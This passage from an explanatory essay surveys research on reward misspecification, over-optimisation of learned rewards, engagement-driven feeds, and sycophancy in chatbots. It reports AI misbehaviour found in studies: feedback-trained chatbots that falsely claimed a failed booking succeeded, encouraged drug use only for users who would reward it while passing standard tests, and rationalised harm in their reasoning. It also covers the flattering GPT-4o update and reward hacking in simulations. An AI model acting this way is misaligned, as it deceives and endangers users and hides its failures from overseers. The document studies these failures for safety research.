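Even if the robot is unsure whether the ground is harmful, it still drives through when it maximises its average reward, because that average is the same as if the ground were certainly harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. The drawback, they note, is that the robot would also drive around a pot of gold.

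Planning for the worst case also needs a point of comparison, since rewards only rank options against each other. If every candidate happens to give one action a score of zero, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every candidate. In the trials, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour on the test map, so that when in doubt it falls back on behaviour Alice had already seen.

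The experiments used small simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when neither had a lava detector and both had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Robots using inverse reward design did worse when a classifier first sorted the readings into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could be unsure about it. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves. They left to future work the study of real designers, who may make the same mistake repeatedly.

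In another version, the robot has two sensors whose readings always match on the test map but differ on lava, which looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A reward based on either sensor would have passed Alice's tests, so the cautious robot goes only to places that both sensors identify as the target. The programming assistant could face a similar problem. Suppose its developer tested it on sessions in which the students who gave high ratings were also the ones who learned the most. A reward for ratings and a reward for learning would have looked equally good. An assistant using inverse reward design would prefer responses that do well on both, and would be wary of giving the finished solution, because the two rewards would score it differently.

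### A goal only one player knows

In an *assistance game*, the person acts alongside the system instead of writing a reward once and leaving. Both receive the same reward, but it depends on a parameter, usually written θ (theta), that only the person knows. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Because the system receives the person's true reward rather than their rating, learning what they want helps it earn more reward.

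Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the student wants to learn and a 40% chance that she only wants the exercise finished. The finished solution is worth 10 to her if she wants it finished and 0 if she wants to learn. Hints are worth 2 if she wants it finished and 10 if she wants to learn. On average, the solution is worth 4 and hints 6.8. Asking her first leads to the right help, worth 10, minus 1 for the time and annoyance. That total of 9 is the highest, so the assistant asks. If it were 95% sure that she wants to learn, hints would be worth 9.6 on average, and it would give them without asking. Training on ratings of single responses tends to discourage such questions, because a question rarely looks like the best answer on its own.

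The person also has reasons to choose their actions carefully. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the system's starting probabilities. The person can therefore work out what the system will conclude from an action, and can choose actions that give it more information. What the system can learn from an action also depends on what the person would do in other situations. For example, a click on "See Solution" means one thing if the student clicks it only when she is stuck, and another if she always clicks it.

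A developer who adopts assistance games has to choose whether θ represents a momentary want or a goal, because the mathematics allows either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the person's preference can change every round, which suits a series of unrelated requests. If θ is what the student wants from the whole course, tonight's request is only partial evidence of it.

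### Building houses in Minecraft

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

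An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, barely helped. Early in training, it didn't know the plan and placed most blocks wrongly, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to decide what to do. A simulated person needed about 200 actions to build the house alone, 203 with the PPO assistant, and 158 with AssistanceZero, which built 27% of the house itself.

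The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant they had trained to imitate a human expert. This training resembles the first stage of building a chatbot. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitating assistant reduced the number of actions the person needed from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. The researchers also had 16 real people each build a house alone and with three helpers. On a five-point scale, the participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

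The result depended heavily on the simulated people used in training. Those who chose rationally, or rationally with random slips, finished 79% to 82% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these simulated people did the worst. The simulated people that were best for training combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. This gives practical support to Armstrong and Mindermann's point that an observer needs to know how people choose before it can tell what they want.

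It is a real advance, but the task leaves out the conflict between wants and goals. Each participant could see the plan as a transparent blueprint, nobody was tempted to build something else, and every correct block was both what they wanted at that moment and part of the finished house. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their method only with imitation, because they found that full RLHF didn't fit the game easily. They suggest training chatbots similarly, with one language model playing a person who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. The judge's verdict would also be a proxy, though the judge would probably be harder to fool than a user in a hurry.

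### When the true goal isn't on the list

The main objection to this approach is that uncertainty protects people only if the true objective is among the possibilities the system considers. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs to give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Otherwise, the system can become both more confident and less accurate as it gathers evidence.

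Suppose an assistant offers a student hints or a full solution each evening, and considers two kinds of student equally likely at first. One only wants finished work and takes the solution on 90% of evenings, while the other wants to learn and takes it on 10%. The real student wants to learn but gives in to temptation, and takes the solution on eight evenings out of ten. Each solution multiplies the odds that she is the first kind by nine, and each evening of hints divides them by nine, so after ten evenings the odds are 9^6, or about 530,000 to 1. The assistant is practically certain that she doesn't care about learning, so it sees no reason to ask her whether she does.

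One reply is to add the missing possibility, a student who wants to learn but takes the solution on 80% of evenings. If all the hypotheses start with equal probability, the same ten evenings leave this one at 61% and the finished-work hypothesis at 39%, so asking becomes worthwhile again. AssistanceZero shows that a system can handle an enormous number of possible goals. But those goals were all houses, drawn from the same data set as the test houses, and nobody has a similar data set of what people want from their lives.

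Another reply is to keep the designer involved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be most valuable for asking follow-up questions, and an answer can introduce a possibility that wasn't on the list if the system has some way to add it. A defender can also point out that a system with a fixed target has only one hypothesis. Even *The Specification Trap* (2025), which criticizes assistance games, grants that they handle uncertainty better than other approaches.

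*The Specification Trap* raises a deeper version of the problem, which is that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If a student has no ranking of learning against sleep, an assistant that keeps looking for one will eventually settle on a ranking she never held. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts its analysis of assistance games from a single complete utility but, as its title says, holds that safety also requires allowing for incomplete preferences. The partial orderings described earlier would be one way to do this, though I'm not aware of anyone who has made them work at the scale of AssistanceZero.

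### When the reward is the target

Most training doesn't keep any of this uncertainty. It takes one learned reward and maximises it, usually with a penalty for drift.

Suppose the assistant writes many candidate explanations and the reward model picks one. Each candidate's score is its true value plus independent noise. Both are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the general formula is

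expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is a half, so a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, because quality and luck contribute equally to a high score. The score overstates the candidate's value, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate is still right, and a longer search still finds better explanations. As Gao and colleagues note, this kind of effect can't by itself lower the true value.

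The result is different if the errors are rare and huge. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one candidate in 1,000, where a fault adds hundreds of points. The number of points added varies each time and is unrelated to quality. The columns below assume the true values have a variance of 1.

| Candidates searched | Score of the winner, normal noise | True value, normal noise | True value, rare huge errors |
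|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

In a small search, the nearly perfect reward model does better than the noisy one. But among 10,000 candidates, one almost certainly gets a faulty score and wins regardless of how good its explanation is, so the winner is no better than a candidate picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the usual penalty for drift may not help when the learned reward has *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained system's probabilities have moved from the original ones. If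 a response has a probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of a million, raising its probability to one in 10,000 adds about 100 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is less than 0.001. With heavy-tailed errors, a system can therefore have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no drift, yet serve people no better than the original did.

If the errors are *light-tailed* and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best system rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, and using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value,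 and they expect that later sources of reward could have heavier tails. Their theorem also shows only that bad systems with little drift exist, not that training will find them, and capping the reward rules out such systems.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known measurements are those of Gao and colleagues in 2022. Asking people for enough judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

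- best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 responses. At d = 4, or about 24 million responses, the chosen response would be no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

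They attributed much of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The decline was smaller with larger proxies. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. They estimated that retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during training would delay the decline but wouldn't remove the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

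According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for response length did not eliminate overoptimization in these methods.

The most useful update is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, because it includes the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

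√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift that a developer allows. More drift than the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation, so the allowed drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for a simplified model. They then tested how the gain depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score with clean labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

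The achievable gain also grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%, and that raising it another 40% would take roughly 60 billion.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine in theory how bad the far end of the curve could be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will end in catastrophe because of its competence, although simple or random behaviour would be safe in the same setting. They note that most known examples of systems exploiting a reward have been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. In their model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces good outcomes,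 which matches the hump in Gao's curves.

### What a low error rate guarantees

Developers usually check a reward model before training on it by measuring its average error, or the share of comparisons it gets right, on data like the data it learned from. A good result on either measure puts only a weak limit on how much harm training on the model could cause.

Suppose that 9,999 of every 10,000 responses in the data are worth 10, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The remaining one is empty flattery worth 0, but the model scores it 20. The average error is only 20/10,000, or 0.002, so the model looks accurate. Yet a system that maximises the learned reward will flatter every time and lose 10 points per response, the largest possible regret. A drift penalty helps if it is strong enough. Under the formula from the start, which multiplies each probability by e^(score/β) and rescales,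 flattery makes up about 1.5% of responses when β is 2, but 69% when β is 1.

The regret can't exceed twice the largest error in any score. To work out a limit on the largest error from the average error, the developer has to know how rare the rarest response in the data is. Here, keeping the regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005. If the rarest response appeared once in a billion, the average error would have to be 100,000 times smaller, and a language model can produce far more than a billion different responses. So a low enough average error does guarantee low regret, but for any average error a developer achieves in practice, there can be a response so rare that a large error in its score barely changes the average.

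*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. Suppose two reward models both rank hints above solutions and solutions above gibberish, but one scores them 1, 0.99 and −1 and the other 1, 0 and −1. If the chatbot gives hints and solutions equally often and never writes gibberish, the first model scores all its responses almost the same. The paper's lower bound on training time is then about 22 times as long as with the second model. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy that separated responses more clearly sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward. The experiments covered only a limited amount of training, though, and a chatbot that learns faster from a reward model also picks up that model's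 mistakes faster.

### Proxies that stop correlating

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they care about in the situations they know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this to define *reward hacking* in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy reward is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a system that optimises such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. The definition excludes measures that were never sensible proxies, and it counts optimisation as a failure only if the developer would have been better off without it.

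One case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds usually come with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so no amount of data about ordinary driving would have revealed the problem.

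The remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for leaving familiar territory:

proxy return − λ√χ²

χ² (chi-squared) compares how often the trained system and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. The theory sets λ to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this χ² penalty counts the situations a system brings about as well as its choices within them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time looked like a small change in behaviour but led to dangerous glucose levels. The χ² penalty also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily. If a system does something half the time that the base policy did once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 2.8 and √χ² is 16. If the base policy did it once in a million times,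 these become 6.2 and 500.

The results below are true rewards, where higher is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the truth.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
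| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Every system did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better with one. For the chatbot, the standard KL penalty reached 16.81, so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. In the pandemic simulation, staying close to familiar behaviour gave up most of the possible improvement. The table somewhat overstates the method's benefit because it shows results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The researchers avoided training the chatbot on the larger reward model because they had found that a system could exploit it too.

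Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring the two uses of a reward together. Their system treats the proxy as evidence that the true reward is *some* function with a correlation of r to it, and then plans for the worst such function, as Alice's robot did. They prove that the true reward, measured in standard deviations, improves by at least

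r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

where p is the improvement in the proxy. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy that has gone up by 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward has gone up by at least 0.2. If χ² is 5, the formula allows a fall of 0.4. The same rise in the proxy can be good news or bad, depending on how far the system went to get it. In five simulated environments, their method had better worst-case results than the earlier remedy. But the guarantee again requires the true reward to be on the list, this time the list of functions with the assumed correlation, and it says nothing about actions that the base policy never takes.

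### Momentary approval as a proxy

A student's approval at the end of a session is a sensible proxy for what she learned, by this definition. Clear explanations please her and teach her, and muddled ones do neither. Suppose an untrained assistant gives three kinds of response, with invented scores out of 10:

| Response | How often | Approval | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 50% | 8 | 8 |
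| Muddled explanation | 45% | 3 | 3 |
| Finished solution with praise | 5% | 9 | 0 |

The correlation between approval and learning is 0.72, which most developers would be happy with. Now the developer trains the assistant on approval, with a drift penalty of strength β:

| Training | Finished solutions | Average approval | Average learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| β = 2 | 13% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
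| β = 1 | 21% | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 42% | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| β = 0.25 | 85% | 8.8 | 1.2 |

At first, training mostly replaces muddled explanations with clear ones, and approval and learning rise together. Once few muddled explanations are left, the only way to raise approval further is to replace clear explanations with finished solutions. By β = 0.5 the student learns less than she did from the untrained assistant, while her approval is still going up. (This is a different failure from conflating means and ends, since nobody here approves of the solution because of what it will lead to.)

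The reward model in this example predicts approval perfectly, so collecting more ratings would not help. This limits what a developer can learn about wants and goals from the measurements above. Gao and Aouad measured the gap between a proxy and the judge who supplied its labels, which narrows with more data. If the judge is the student at the end of a pleasant evening, there is a second gap between her judgement and her goal, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. When approval stands in for a long-term goal, the curves could therefore bend down earlier than theirs, and nobody would see it in the ratings.

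A drift penalty protects the student only as well as the original assistant served her. If that assistant already gave solutions to most people who asked, staying close to it would preserve that behavior. Treating approval as evidence is more reliable, as long as the system considers the possibility that she likes a response that doesn't help her. A developer who wants to know where an assistant is on the curve has to measure student learning with the trained assistant's responses, because the 0.72 describes the assistant before training.

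## What happens when products optimise momentary approval

Social media companies were ranking posts by people's immediate reactions long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings, so much of the theory and field evidence comes from research on feeds. A company can easily measure how long someone spends on its feed, but rarely whether that time did them any good.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who wants only to please but judges by what people eat can make the guest worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an online platform would likewise go wrong if it inferred its users' welfare from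 their behaviour, even if their welfare was all it cared about.

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but during a session it makes decisions only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

A session then has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. Each item is worth v to it on average, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the session goes on for as long as each item hooks system 1, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. If the time spent on one item would be worth W elsewhere, then

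- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app.

Suppose the student uses a video app to watch programming tutorials. Each video is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and she could spend the same time on something else worth 1.

| Content | q | p | Videos per session | Utility to her |
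|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| At her limit | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Past her limit | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fifth rows both have sessions of 20 videos, but she gains 20 in one and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her sessions will get steadily longer until she suddenly stops coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero.

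Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that grabs attention can also be better to watch. Suppose the value of each video rises from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her utility then peaks at 11 when p = 0.5, but her sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.93, where her utility is back to zero. This is over-optimisation with session length as the proxy. Judging a feature such as autoplay also requires knowing what it plays, just as automatic refills in the party example do more harm with chips than with salad.

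Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that normative assumptions of this kind can't be derived from observation, and someone who spends an evening on silly videos after a hard week might reject this one. The model also assumes that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them. It shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often this happens.

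### How far ahead a user has to look

In Kleinberg's model, the user can only stay or leave, but a real user can also try to train the algorithm by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with each item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and uses her choices to infer what type of user she is.

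One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and keep her listening longer. To get calmer recommendations later, she has to skip the singer's songs now, even though she would enjoy them.

Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. If enough other listeners pull the algorithm toward the singer, skipping pays only if her horizon is longer than

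10/(10 − 8) = 5 songs.

Her horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is her discount factor, so γ has to be above 0.8. With a shorter horizon, she plays the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm has in effect trained her. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, she would need a horizon of 20 songs. She needs the longest horizon when the temptation is nearly as good as the alternative, although she then loses less from each lapse.

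A signal that takes a little effort to send can help. Suppose the app adds a "not interested" button that takes her 1 unit of effort to press, and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm ones. The horizon she needs falls from 5 songs to 3.5. She no longer has to skip all the singer's songs to show what she wants, because she can press the button and still play almost half of them.

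Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how they behave. People who are unsure of their preferences would presumably find it harder to steer the algorithm. The model also covers chatbots, and Shirali mentions one for therapy that keeps conversations going by validating people's emotions, even when this delays their progress. A student who tells her assistant not to give her solutions is sending the same kind of costly signal, which works only if the company has built the assistant to respond to it.

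### What a ranked feed selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) to find out how far engagement and preference diverge in practice. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

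The chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. If a ranked feed is angry, its reader may simply follow angry people. Comparing the two feeds removes most of that explanation, and asking about each tweet tests whether readers wanted the angrier ones. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed, in standard deviations of the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Difference |
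|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's randomised tests had already shown that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, therefore, the algorithm favoured what people did over what they said they wanted. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred its choices. Both differences in stated preference are small, so the audit supports only the narrower claim that ranking by engagement does worse with content that provokes people, not the claim that it gives people mostly what they dislike.

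Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. People said they wanted less abuse of their own side, not less abuse in general. This analysis was exploratory, and many people's small sets of tweets may have included no civil ones from the other side.

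A survey answer about a tweet isn't a considered goal either, since participants gave about twenty in a row, each about a single post. The audit also covered only one moment in time. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation over up to three months, so a bad feeling after a tweet may not last.

Later work on X suggests that an algorithm's effects depend heavily on which reactions it counts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in those users' feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm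 amplified correlated at −0.15 with their own.

People's likes and reposts also correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies didn't (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and an algorithm that counts angry replies as interest will show users more posts that make them angry.

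This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it directly. Epstein and colleagues observed correlations, and their records of people's own reactions come from only 149 participants. In a replication, the amplified values correlated very slightly (0.04) with Republicans' own values, while the mismatch for Democrats remained.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of this problem in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic: it told people what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using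 ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to its second, more specific explanation, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

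An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The main signal always scores honesty higher than flattery, but once the thumbs ratings have more than a third of the weight, training pushes the model toward flattery. A developer who tried a weight of 0.2 would see no reversal and might conclude that the new signal was safe.

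Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

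The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people used the model. The company had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the model served people better. The expert testers, whose judgement didn't depend on those ratings, did notice something.

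OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday after the release, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and give people more control over the chatbot's personality.

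This is valuable evidence because it comes from a training change in a real product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report what happened when it removed the thumbs signal alone. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals the company was watching over the weekend when it concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. People who liked single responses in a trial may have liked the model less after a few days.

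### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did isolate the training signal, though with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had another language model play the users and give the feedback. They collected conversations, trained the chatbot toward the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated, and repeated the process with each new version. In most settings, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well before this training, so the later changes came from the training.

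They tested four kinds of conversation:

- *Booking*: the chatbot tries to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool fails. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- *Therapy*: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. It learned to encourage them.
- *Advice*: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks.
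- *Politics*: the user asks a loaded question. It learned to agree strongly, however extreme the user's views.

The booking example shows the difference between a momentary want and a goal. The user's goal is to travel, but she gives a thumbs-up before she discovers that she has no ticket.

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded this. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, and it still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that looked at average behaviour would see nothing wrong.

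The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety training data improved the chatbot's scores on the safety tests but had little effect in the therapy setting, even at up to three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

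Real users may not give such feedback. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful responses in certain situations, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. They argue, however, that the 2% result requires only a small minority of such users. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from paid annotators taught language models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards.

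### What flattery does to people

Experiments show that people approve of responses that distort their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

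They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a response that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

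| Experiment | People | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

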